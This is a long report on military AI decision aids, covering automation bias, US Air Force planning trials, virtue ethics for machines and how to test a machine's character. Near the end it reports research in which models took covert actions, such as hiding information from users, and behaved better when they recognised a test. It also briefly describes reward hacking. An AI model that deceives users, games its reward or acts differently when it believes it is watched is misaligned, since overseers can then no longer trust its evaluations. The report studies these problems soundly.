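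The experiment may also underestimate how often officers would follow bad advice at work, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. The officer in the opening case sees "launcher" on her screen first, and may then look at the video for signs of one.

Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed US cadets about AI and future war in 2024. In 2025, Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey that varies several features of a scenario to find out which ones affect people's answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are reassuring, but the same people may act differently under time pressure.

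### British defence and security users

Interviews can suggest why people in different jobs rely on machines differently. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) held ten interviews of about an hour each with people in British defence and security. The interviewees included two Army majors, an Army reservist, a 23-year Air Force veteran, engineers, analysts and a counter-terrorism policing official.

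Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard identified three ways these people described trust. Some described absolute trust, which means handing a task over completely, or as one put it, "the ability to be hands off". Others described interactional trust, which grows or shrinks with experience, so the user is always ready to take back control. The rest described self-based trust, which depends on the user's own understanding of the system and ability to control it.

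Junior personnel, mostly in land forces, tended towards absolute trust. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard link this to training to follow orders without question, and one interviewee described trusting a system "because I'm told to". Pilots and others who make their own decisions tended towards self-based trust, and people in technical, security and intelligence jobs were often in between.

If these patterns are general, an army could cause over-reliance by issuing an aid through the chain of command, because a junior soldier might treat the order to use it as proof that it works. But ten interviews are far too few to establish differences between ranks or services, particularly when several of the interviewees were civilian specialists. Some people also expressed more than one kind of trust. The study is more useful for training, where it suggests that a pilot who wants to know what to do if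 the system fails needs different instruction from a soldier who has never thought to ask.

### Explanations, alarms and mistakes

An aid can be more transparent without being easier to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias which found that the best designs make people think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. For a targeting aid, this suggests that an unmarked view of the truck may be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software identified it as a launcher.

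A civil aviation accident in 2009 shows that highly trained people can have trouble with too much information. Ice disrupted an Air France airliner's speed measurements over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. According to CSET, the aircraft was warning them of a stall, but there were so many alerts that it was extremely hard to recognize what was happening. Heavy reliance on automation may also have left the pilots with too little practice flying without it.

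Users can also misunderstand a system because somebody has changed it. Boeing added software to help keep the 737 Max stable but did not communicate the change well to pilots before the two crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Pilots could override the software, but when it activated wrongly they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Unannounced updates to a targeting aid could cause the same confusion.

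Trust can also fall too far after a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which this happened with systems that were normally very reliable. The Air Force veteran in Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's study said that when a good human team asks a colleague for something beyond his ability and he fails, the team adapts to his limits instead of losing trust in him. An officer could treat her aid the same way, but only if somebody could tell her why it had marked the milk lorry as a launcher.

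### Trials of software that writes battle plans

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI on a harder task than identifying a vehicle. In three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft, weapons and sensors to use against a set of targets.

In DASH 2, a headquarters using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude gave these figures in a speech reported by Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. He added that not all of the AI's plans were necessarily viable. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

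The official account was more positive, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted. Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. About 70 per cent of one system's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Both accounts may be accurate, since people also make mistakes when they plan under pressure.

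In DASH 3, six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a US military release, AI systems generated plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

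The comparison uses the best machine but typical human performance, which makes the machines look better. Breaking Defense (2026) reported more cautiously that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans. An army choosing a system would also want to know how the other six algorithms did, how many human planners took part, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

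These headline results measure speed, the number of options and the quality of plans, but not trust. They do not show whether operators could tell good plans from bad ones. A planner who gets only 48 per cent of his own plans right might still be good at spotting flaws in somebody else's, or he might miss the same things there too.

Later trials have added a little evidence. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reported that early analysis of a larger experiment in May 2026 again showed faster decisions. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (ExecutiveGov, September 2026) reported that researchers collected data on operators' workload in the most recent DASH event. Workload affects how carefully people can check advice, but an operator may have a light workload because she has stopped checking.

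The volume of output makes checking difficult. In DASH 2, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, around 90 of the 300 would be flawed. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take an operator five hours. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the work, told DefenseScoop that the software could rank its solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. The operator would then not have to read all 300, but she would depend on the software to select the ones she saw.

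### Is a human reviewer enough?

Many people regard a human reviewer as the main safeguard against a machine's mistakes. This safeguard works best if the reviewer is likely to be right when the machine is wrong. Suppose an officer's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. If she misjudges one case in ten, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she will let through about five of the wrong ones. But if the software fails mainly in fog, where she misjudges half of all cases, she will let through about 25. If she accepts every recommendation, she will let through all 50.

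A cautious officer who misjudges one case in ten will also reject about 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, and some of the launchers she doesn't strike may fire on her own soldiers.

Better software can also make the reviewer less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations has less reason to look closely at the next one. She may make fewer mistakes overall with such software, but she will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

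The Patriot incidents show that a human reviewer is not always a sufficient safeguard, but they do not show that review is useless. Defenders of human review can reply that the Army trained its crews badly and encouraged them to trust the system, and that a service can instead train crews well and encourage them to question it. The West Point results offer this reply some support. The cadets followed bad advice much less often than the public did, though perhaps only because they were better at recognizing aeroplanes. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of whether an organisation's policies still match what its systems can do.

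Interface design can also help. Software could prompt the officer to make her own identification before showing its answer, as the experiments did, or show her the evidence most likely to prove that answer wrong. Both steps take time, so they suit planning a strike better than responding to an incoming missile. A commander who wants fast decisions may also be tempted to turn these features off.

Sources disagree somewhat about where to concentrate these efforts. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places the main risks in how people use machines and over-rely on them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that problems such as opacity begin with design, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The group wants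 certification before the government awards a contract. Its argument is persuasive for anything an operator cannot change. For example, Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier in a partly uncrewed convoy who needs to know what the other trucks will do at an obstacle. Even if she is trained to ask, the system can answer only if its engineers have built in that ability.

A military could test how well review works before relying on it. The DASH experiments already bring together operators, software and people who can judge a plan. The Air Force could add plans with known flaws, such as relying on a sensor that cannot see through cloud, and count how many the operators catch in the time they would have in combat.

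## Can a machine have virtues, or only the people who use it?

Catching a machine's mistake takes skill, but the reviewer also has to care enough to look for it. The officer with two minutes to judge the truck could press "accept" without watching the video, and whether she watches depends partly on her character. Philosophers disagree about whether the software could have character too. Some think a machine can learn virtues from examples. Others reply that a virtue needs a motive and that machines have none. Still others look for virtue only in the people who use the machine.

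### What an Aristotelian virtue requires

Suppose the officer does watch the video, notices a child's bicycle strapped to the back of the truck, and rejects the strike. She may have done the right thing, but this alone does not show that she has the virtue of restraint. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) cites three conditions that Aristotle set for a virtuous act: the person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. If the officer rejected the strike only because she feared an inquiry, the family would be just as safe, but she would not have chosen restraint for its own sake.

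In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe the virtuous person as someone who sees what a situation calls for, does it, and feels as she should about it. People acquire a virtue through habituation, practice that begins under the guidance of someone who already has it. A recruit may at first tell the truth only because his sergeant insists. After enough practice, he may come to value honesty and learn whom to tell, when, and how much.

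| Requirement | In the officer | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | She notices the bicycle, though nobody told her to look for one | Plausible for things like those in its training data, doubtful for others |
| Practical wisdom | She judges how much the bicycle should count when soldiers are also at risk | Disputed |
| Right motive | She holds fire for the sake of whoever is in the truck | Only if having an objective counts as having a motive |
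| Fitting feeling | The thought of killing a family troubles her | Nobody has shown that a machine feels anything |
| Habituation | Years of practice formed her disposition | Training changes behaviour in a similar way |
| Firm character | She would do the same tomorrow, under pressure | Steady until somebody retrains it |

Engineers can make progress on perception and habituation, because they can observe what a system detects and how training changes it. Motive and feeling are harder, since good behaviour does not prove that a system has either. The dispute is largely about whether a machine without motives or feelings could still have something worth calling a virtue.

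### Virtues learned from examples

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, think a machine could have virtues. They use "moral" as AI researchers use "intelligent", to describe what a machine does. They would count a machine as moral for all practical purposes if people dealing with it could not tell its moral behaviour from a human's. They set aside whether such a machine would have true morality or only simulate it.

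Berberich and Diepold prefer virtue ethics to rule-based theories because learning is central to it. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general truths, and that knowledge of cases comes from experience, so even a clever young person cannot have it. Machine learning programs also improve through experience of cases. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its future choices to earn more. Berberich and Diepold suggest that a moral reward could come from other people's reactions, from the machine's review of its own past actions, and from the example of admirable people.

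They use a technique called inverse reinforcement learning to learn from such examples. Developers first record how admirable people behave in many situations. A program then estimates what reward those people were probably pursuing, and the machine learns to act in ways that earn the same reward. This method avoids the need to define restraint exactly. A written definition will leave something out, and a machine may exploit the omission to earn its reward in a way its designers never intended, a fault known as reward hacking.

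Examples of virtuous behavior for a machine to learn from are hard to collect. Berberich and Diepold consider the lives of historical figures, such as those Plutarch wrote, but expect them to be too few and too remote from present conditions. They propose asking many people to act out their choices in standard situations. People who know they are being recorded will probably behave better than usual, which helps because the aim is to collect examples of good behavior.

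A harder problem is that the same behaviour can fit several motives. An officer might always hold fire when children are near. If the records show children outdoors only in daylight, a program could infer either that she cares about children or that she prefers to strike at night, and both motives would explain every choice in the data. The difference would appear only when a child was out after dark. Berberich and Diepold recognise that learned behaviour may not carry over to new surroundings. They add that morally extreme situations are rare and that staging real ones for training would be wrong, so realistic simulation may be the best option.

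They also argue that the hardest part of a moral situation is often noticing it. When an elderly woman boards a full bus, most passengers know someone should offer her a seat, but a passenger looking at his phone may never see her. A machine would also need to notice such situations, and Berberich and Diepold think it could learn to do so from examples of what people attend to. In the officer's case, this would mean software that treats the bicycle as important even though it was searching for a launcher.

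Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, adapted from a 2022 article, applies this approach to weapons. It starts from the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that armed robots need only behave better than the average soldier, and that this standard is lower than people like to think. Arkin relied mainly on a US Army medical study from the Iraq War, in which troops admitted to war crimes or said they had seen unreported ones. A robot feels no anger over a dead friend. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait in doubtful cases where a soldier might reasonably shoot in self-defence.

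Arkin's design blocks a weapon from firing unless doing so would comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement in its program. Howard thinks a drone with this design would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which US forces attacked in October 2015, because the hospital's coordinates would have been on its list of protected sites. This safeguard works only if somebody enters the right coordinates, or if the drone can see and recognise a protective emblem. It also relies on rules, which Howard accepts cannot cover every contingency. He and others therefore want to add neural networks that develop "habits of moral response", roughly as children do.

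Arkin himself objects to this addition because a neural network's competence is opaque, so the robot could not give a moral justification for its choice and the operator could not reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too and often invent their justifications afterwards. But a soldier's justification is useful even if he made it up later, because his commander can question it and hold him to it next time. Soldiers also differ, so one soldier's bad habit does not automatically spread to the whole brigade. Howard hopes robots will be morally diverse too, but a thousand drones running the same model would differ very little.

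The functional view is most persuasive where human character often fails. A soldier who has just lost a friend, for example, may have real virtues and still act worse than the machine. If the machine holds back, it makes no difference to the family in the truck whether it does so out of concern for them or because engineers trained it to.

### Why character may need a motive

The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in "Robots, Trust and War" (2011) that an army made up mainly of robots could not win a counter-insurgency, a war against fighters who hide among civilians, because winning requires the civilians' trust. Simpson distinguished predictive trust, which is only reliance, from normative trust, in which people count on others to take them into account. For example, a villager may predict that a patrol will pass at noon without believing that it cares what happens to him.

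Simpson thought that the most important kind of normative trust depends on good character. A person of good character consistently values certain things and can act sensibly in light of them. A robot that only follows rules will sooner or later do something perverse. For instance, a robot with a rule to fire on vehicles that do not stop at a checkpoint might fire on an ambulance.

Simpson saw another difficulty with giving robots motives. People could then care about the robots and hold them responsible, so losing one would matter morally, as losing a soldier does. Making robots trustworthy would therefore remove the main moral reason for sending them. He also argued that a government using expendable troops would signal that it could abandon the war at any time, which would give civilians less reason to trust it.

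Critics answered in 2019 that civilians seldom have good evidence of a soldier's character. Discipline and the threat of punishment make soldiers behave much the same whatever their motives, and a foreign army's idea of good character may differ from the villagers'. People can also trust someone to perform a role. A driver may trust her regular mechanic to fix her car, and feel let down if he does it badly, without knowing whether he is otherwise a good man. Villagers might trust a robot patrol in the same limited way. Deploying robots also sends an uncertain signal, because a government that loses no soldiers faces less pressure at home to withdraw.

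The reply makes a good case that an army could win some trust without character, but it does not show that robots could have character. Trust in a role also covers fewer situations than trust in someone's character. If a patrol that guards a market came across a flood, a woman in labour or a quarrel over a well, villagers who trusted it only as a guard would have to guess how it would respond. How villagers would respond to a robot army is an empirical question that neither side can settle by argument.

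### Would it be wrong to build a virtuous machine?

In *Out of Character*, Tonkens (2012) argues that virtue ethics does not permit the creation of virtuous autonomous machines. Tonkens holds that engineers who build a machine to follow a moral theory should at least check that the theory permits them to build it, and concludes that they should look elsewhere for a moral framework.

A machine that was fully a moral agent would no longer be only a tool. Tonkens suggests that it would have some claim to respect, and that assigning it duties without its consent might be wrong, as it usually is with people. An army that built a virtuous combat robot would therefore be creating a moral agent in order to conscript it. The army could avoid this wrong by giving the robot less autonomy, but it would then no longer be building an autonomous moral agent.

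This argument applies only to machines that have interests of their own. Berberich and Diepold's functional definition does not require any, so an army could build a machine that was virtuous in their sense without wronging it. Many people also think that states may sometimes conscript citizens, so a lack of consent does not settle the question. Aristotle's idea of flourishing, which means living well according to one's function rather than feeling happy, offers another possible reply. If designers can supply a machine's function, a robot built to protect convoys might flourish by protecting them. Tonkens leaves open whether giving the machine a say in its purpose would solve the problem.

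Tonkens also doubts that combat robots could be courageous, and notes that the argument does not necessarily apply to machines that only give advice. An army could therefore accept the whole argument and still try to make the officer's software sensitive to bicycles.

### Moral agents and useful descriptions

The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate two questions. The first is whether a machine is a moral agent, meaning something that acts for reasons and can be responsible for what it does. The second is whether words such as "restraint" usefully describe its behaviour. Engineers speak of metal "fatigue" without believing that metal feels tired, and the word helps them predict when a wing will crack. Wood is likewise willing to call some machines "ethical", although he holds that machines only execute processes and never act in the philosophical or legal sense.

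"Restraint" is a useful word for software if it predicts what the software will do in new cases. Suppose a program withholds its recommendation when a target is near houses. If it also does so near tents, a bus queue and a crowded ferry, none of which appeared in its training, then "restraint" describes a real pattern. If it does so only near houses, it is more accurate to call it a filter for houses, and an officer who thought the program was restrained might mistakenly trust it near the ferry.

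Calling software "restrained" can mislead people, as the word "trust" can. An officer who hears her software described this way may stop looking for bicycles herself. Experiments can show whether people attribute virtues to machines, but not whether those people are right.

Whether a machine is a moral agent matters mainly for responsibility. Wood and Rebera say that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never its responsibility, which people must then redistribute among themselves. One can accept this and still think "restraint" describes the software's behavior well.

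### Virtue in the person who deploys the machine

Wood and Rebera argue that the virtue needed to use opaque systems well has to come from people. In their view, no set of rules can capture a good officer's sense of what matters, and if rules could, engineers would probably have programmed them already. They mention the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or sunning himself but whom the law still allows an army to kill. A targeting system may correctly identify him as an enemy but miss the detail that would make a person hesitate, and designers cannot train it on every such detail.

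This argument works better against Arkin's rules than against learned systems. A neural network does not depend on a rulebook either, and engineers cannot write down exactly how it recognises a face. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill that nobody can codify. Wood and Rebera's stronger point is that people can notice something important that they were not looking for, and stop. A general-purpose model might well mention the bather if someone asked it to describe the picture, but it is less clear that a system searching for targets would treat him as a reason to wait.

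Wood and Rebera's practical advice does not depend on whether a machine can have virtues. They treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload use up and rest restores. A veteran uses less of it on a familiar decision than a novice does. Because opaque systems bring extra risks, the default should be not to deploy them. A commander should consider one only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the important decisions ahead of her, and only after looking for a more transparent system or a subordinate with time to spare.

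Wood and Rebera imagine a commander watching an enemy mobilise. She can handle the current threats, but another front or sabotage behind her lines would overload her. She might hand the analysis of surveillance data to an opaque system, or let interceptors launch when they detect certain triggers. She might even delegate every step of targeting, but only against incoming missiles and drones. The less she understands a system, the more tightly she should limit where and how long it operates. She needs honesty to assess her own condition and courage to admit that she is near her limit. If a subordinate lacks these virtues, a superior should take over the decision.

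Fatigue impairs the judgment a commander needs to recognise how tired she is. A superior could normally step in, but in this example her superiors are as overloaded as she is. Fixed limits, such as maximum hours on duty, would help because they do not depend on her self-knowledge. Wood and Rebera accept such rules as a check on intuition, though they doubt any rule can replace it. Timing is also a problem, because a commander who delegates only when she is nearly exhausted will be supervising the machine when she is least able to.

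### Handlers and working dogs

In a companion proposal, Wood goes further and suggests that people who work with opaque autonomous systems should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with combat dogs, rather than as users. He objects to other writers' comparison of such systems to child soldiers because he thinks it makes the systems sound too unpredictable and brings in the wrong of using children as soldiers. He also criticizes the popular image of the centaur, half human and half machine, because it hides how independently the machine can operate.

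A working dog is also opaque and partly independent, yet soldiers trust it. Training affects how a dog does a task as well as whether it can. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch a ball, but the retriever runs straight for it while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Wood notes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about animals. Tank commanders similarly learn to sense when something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what. Wood thinks this familiarity, with some technical knowledge, lets a handler judge when it is safe to "take off the leash".

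Under this proposal, the handler would start work long before deployment. She would take part in the system's training and try to trick or break it to see firsthand how it fails. In the field, she would decide whether she could lawfully use the system there, and she could refuse. Afterwards, she would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. Her part in the training matters partly because she would be responsible for the system's mistakes, as a dog handler is for the dog's.

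Wood acknowledges that the analogy between dogs and machines fails in several places. A dog's mistake usually comes from its particular circumstances, whereas one fault in a networked system can affect many weapons at once. Machines err because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or frenzy, so the handler has to look for different signs. A dog can also be sincere with its handler, while a machine's friendly signals may just be programming.

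Armies may not want soldiers to form the kind of bond with robots that makes dog teams work. Wood cites reports from 2009 of a bomb-disposal soldier who cried when he brought in a broken robot named "Scooby-Doo" and asked the repair shop to put it back together. Another soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies send robots partly so that soldiers don't have to take such risks. Wood suggests moving the same AI program between vehicles, so that the handler keeps her partner when a vehicle is lost.

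The analogy has other weaknesses. A dog's ears and posture show the fear that may make it bolt, but software may fail without any outward sign unless its engineers build in a reliable one. Software can also change overnight after an update, unlike a dog, and the handler might then have to learn its habits again. One handler usually works with one dog, while the operator in the Autonomous Warrior exercise managed 17 vehicles. If all 17 ran the same software, her knowledge of one might carry over to the rest, but she could not watch them all as a handler watches a dog.

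Wood says handlers should regard the machine as a collaborator whether or not it is an agent. This attitude may make them more careful, because they will not assume it works as predictably as a hammer. The same attitude may also lead them to expect loyalty or concern that the machine does not have.

### Does automation remove the practice that virtue needs?

Both proposals depend on armies continuing to produce officers with good judgment. Vallor argues that automation may prevent this, a danger she calls "moral deskilling" by analogy with machinists whose skills lost their value when factories bought automated tools. If people acquire virtues through practice, soldiers who no longer decide when to use force will not learn to decide well.

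Vallor doubts that keeping a person "on the loop" would solve the problem. She imagines an automated system that answers cyberattacks, with a human supervisor who can veto each counterattack. To be fit to overrule the system, the supervisor must have made many such decisions herself, learning from mistakes and from more experienced people, but the system now makes those decisions. The first supervisors could draw on their earlier careers, but their successors would have no such experience. Someone overseeing dozens of drones may have even less room for discretion than an air traffic controller, and having only a fraction of a second to veto an action gives her little practice in moral judgment.

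Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might one day use force more justly than soldiers do. She thinks something would still be lost, because moral skill is valuable in itself, as craftsmanship is even when a factory can make equally good furniture. She also argues that military virtue keeps soldiers within the moral community. It gives them reasons for restraint, helps them live with what they have done, and allows civilians to welcome them home. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference or hostility that met many Vietnam veterans. This contrast is weak evidence, because the wars differed in many ways besides how people saw the soldiers' virtue.

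In *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?*, Hasselberger (2024) also worries that wide use of military AI may undermine the conditions for courage, deep loyalty and practical wisdom, and encourage "technocratic" vices instead. The public might then stop seeing the armed forces as a civic institution and start seeing them as an extension of technocratic power.

Wood and Rebera answer that commanders who follow their default, deploying opaque systems only when they must, will still get practice because they will make most decisions themselves. They picture a commander's judgment as a meter that starts full at 100 and runs down to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks to a machine should end the day close to 0. If she does not, she delegated too soon and should reflect on why.

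This is a useful prompt for reflection but a poor test. Suppose a commander has good reason to expect a night attack, delegates some work at dusk to save her strength, and finishes with 40 left because the attack never comes. Her decision was sensible, because aiming to finish at 0 would have left her nothing for a surprise. The default is also hard to maintain in an organisation that wants quick decisions, as the US defence department does in its January 2026 AI strategy. Wood and Rebera also accept that one narrow skill may still fade if commanders always delegate the same task first, and they know of no sure remedy.

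Their default also conflicts somewhat with the handler proposal, which requires long familiarity with a system. An officer who uses her software only in emergencies will not get to know it as a handler knows a dog. She could practise with it on exercises and still make most real decisions herself. Vallor doubts that simulators have the moral gravity that produces real virtue, but an exercise may be enough to learn how a machine fails.

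Deskilling remains a prediction. Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that computers have often freed workers for more demanding tasks. An army could test this prediction by comparing officers who have used automated targeting for several years with similar officers who have not, and asking both groups to judge difficult cases unaided.

### What drone pilots in Ukraine show

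The war in Ukraine offers some evidence, though it bears more directly on how fighting from a distance challenges military virtue. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that pilots who fly drones from thousands of kilometres away need little courage because they are in no danger. They also have less scope for mercy, since they often act as part of a team and may not be free to spare someone on their own. Other writers have concluded that such personnel need clear rules more than virtues.

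In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) reply that new weapons disrupt the virtues much less than this suggests. The Church condemned the crossbow in 1139, but soldiers went on being brave and merciful after crossbows, rifles and aircraft arrived. Applying rules also takes good judgment, because someone has to recognise the exceptions. Rebera and Wood say that the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine has clearly shown how much the martial virtues still matter. Many of these pilots work close to the front and are in almost constant danger, so they need physical courage in the ordinary sense.

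Distance may not prevent people from feeling appropriate emotions either. Howard points out that a remote drone operator often watches a target for hours and sees the target's wife and children, which an artillery officer seldom does. He thinks this helps explain the high reported rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators.

This is a good reply to Sparrow but only a partial reply to Vallor, who is concerned with systems that choose targets for the pilot. A pilot who steers a drone through its camera still chooses whom to attack, and may turn away at the last moment, so he gets the practice that virtue requires. If onboard software picks the final target, as it reportedly did at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, he has less to decide and less to learn from. The pilots' example shows that people can exercise virtue through a machine, but not that they will still acquire it once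 the machine selects the targets.

Vallor proposes automating only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leaving real decisions to soldiers everywhere else. Defence against incoming missiles probably meets that standard. The strike on the truck is less clear, because two minutes is short but still enough time to notice a bicycle. She also suggests using AI to improve soldiers' judgment, for example by pointing out morally important features of a scene or showing soldiers how their decisions compare with norms of restraint. The officer's software could highlight the bicycle and leave her to decide what it means, but if it always did this, she might stop noticing such details herself.

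## Can a machine's character be tested as a soldier's is?

Armed forces judge the character of their own people even though philosophers disagree about what a virtue is. They watch how cadets and officers behave, ask others who have served with them, and decide whom to trust with a command. Engineers can watch a machine's behaviour too, so an army could try to assess the machine's character in much the same way, whether or not it has motives or feelings.

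### How armed forces assess people

The US Air Force Academy's *Developing Leaders of Character at USAFA* (2022), a manual binding on staff and cadets, defines a leader of character as someone who respects the dignity of others and practises habits consistent with the Air Force's values of integrity, service and excellence. On this view, people can change their character at any age through the choices they make and the people they spend time with. The Academy therefore assesses cadets mainly to develop them. An instructor, a coach or an older cadet tells the cadet where she is strong and weak, gives her something difficult to do, and helps her when it goes badly.

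The manual divides moral conduct into four steps: noticing that a situation matters, reasoning about it, deciding, and acting. The officer judging the truck has to notice the bicycle, weigh it against the danger to her soldiers, decide to reject the strike, and then press the button while her commander waits. She could manage the first three steps and fail at the fourth, which the Academy calls the "decision-action gap". Its example is cadets who have firmly decided to jump from a high platform into a swimming pool but find at the edge that they cannot. Fear, time pressure, social norms and badly designed rewards widen the gap.

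For several years every entering cadet took the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about how people reason through moral problems. It measures reasoning but not action, so a cadet might score well and still stay on the platform. Observers have to assess how cadets act. *The Future Frontier of Military Leadership*, an opinion piece published in October 2025, says that the US military measures fitness and marksmanship very well but struggles to measure "moral fitness". The article also claims that early programmes use validated indicators of integrity and empathy, though it gives little evidence for this.

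### What the leadership manuals look for

Assessors also need to know which qualities to look for. In *Character in English-Language Military Leadership Doctrine*, Breede and Crossan (2026) examined how the armed forces of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland describe good character. They compared 19 publications, just under 1,750 pages in all, with a framework that Mary Crossan and others had developed for leaders in general. The framework divides character into 11 dimensions, such as courage and humility, and 62 smaller elements. Breede and Crossan searched for all of these terms, along with "character", "virtue" and "vice", and checked each use in context so that, for instance, a factor "driving a decision" did not count as a mention of drive. This left more than 7,800 uses.

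Judgment and its elements came up most often, with 1,115 mentions, followed by accountability (967) and humility (946). Collaboration had 210, temperance 94 and humanity 61. Courage also received relatively little attention. Breede and Crossan add that none of the six armed forces recognised how far the dimensions depend on one another. In their framework, strong courage can become recklessness without the support of temperance and humility, and the remedy is to strengthen those two rather than weaken courage.

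Temperance and humanity are the dimensions closest to what the officer needs when she considers holding fire. An assessor relying on these manuals would learn a good deal about her judgment but very little about her restraint.

Counting words is a rough way to measure emphasis, however. Soldiers may write less about courage because they take it for granted. Canada's four volumes hardly use the word "character" but discuss many of its elements at length. A different framework might also reveal different gaps, and Crossan helped create the one used here. Breede and Crossan stress that they studied what doctrine contains, not how armed forces train people or how those people behave, so their figures are not evidence that soldiers lack humanity. But the figures suggest that an army wanting to test a machine for character would not find a complete standard in its own leadership manuals.

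### From conduct to disposition

An assessor who calls an officer restrained is inferring a stable disposition from her actions. The inference is much stronger if she has shown restraint in different situations over several years than if she has rejected one strike, and stronger still if people who see different sides of her, such as her sergeant and her commander, agree that she is restrained. Breede and Crossan prefer a framework based on observable behaviour because nobody can observe intentions. Such a framework is easier to apply to machines, but it leaves out the right motive, which many philosophers consider essential to virtue.

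Psychologists have long objected that situations predict conduct better than traits do. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that people behave much less consistently across situations than the idea of a broad trait implies. Correlations between measures of a trait and behaviour seldom exceeded about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63 per cent of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. An assessor who saw only the hurried students would have thought most of them callous.

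Defenders of character traits reply that single acts are a poor test because people's behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many occasions. Suppose an officer's restraint in any one situation has a correlation of 0.3 with her restraint in any other. Her average over 20 situations would then have a correlation of about 0.90 with her average over 20 new ones, but only about 0.52 with her conduct in a single new situation. Her record could therefore be an excellent guide to how restrained she will be over the next few years, but only a moderate guide to what she will do in a single situation.

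The Academy's account of the decision-action gap agrees with much of the objection, since it lists time pressure and social norms among the causes. According to the account, cadets can learn to close the gap, partly by rehearsing their response to a temptation. Rehearsal helps most when the situation resembles the one they practised.

### Testing a machine instead

Machines are in some ways much easier to test. Engineers can run software through thousands of situations, including some that would be too dangerous or cruel to stage for a person. They can show it the same truck twice, once with the bicycle and once without, and be sure it does not remember the first time. If every copy is identical, a result for one applies to all.

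More trials do not remove Mischel's difficulty. In the example above, even a record of conduct in infinitely many situations would correlate at only about 0.55 with conduct in one new situation. The figure for a particular machine might be higher or lower. To measure it, evaluators would have to vary the situations, because showing the machine the same truck 10,000 times would establish only how it treats that truck.

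Tests can also miss rare failures. If a machine makes no wrongful recommendation in 3,000 independent trials, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An army that used it for 10,000 recommendations might still receive up to about ten wrongful ones. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, and the software may behave differently if they do not.

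A machine does not get tired or frightened, so in one sense its dispositions are steadier than a soldier's. But retraining or new instructions can change them quickly, so an assessment applies only to the version and instructions that the evaluators tested.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that they had trained models not to take covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information from a user. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models' written reasoning also referred more often to the possibility of a test, and models took fewer covert actions when they recognised one. The two organisations therefore could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

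People behave better under observation too, which is one reason assessors value the opinion of comrades who have seen a soldier exhausted, bored and off duty. An army could test software similarly by running it unannounced on live data in a headquarters and recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone who might act on them. Its inputs would then be the same as in real use. Evaluators would still have to stage any emergencies that did not occur during the trial, and the model would be more likely to recognise those as tests. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to measure narrower qualities in two programmes, one on a system's ethical readiness and the other on how closely its decisions match a person's.

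### Whether people see virtue in machines

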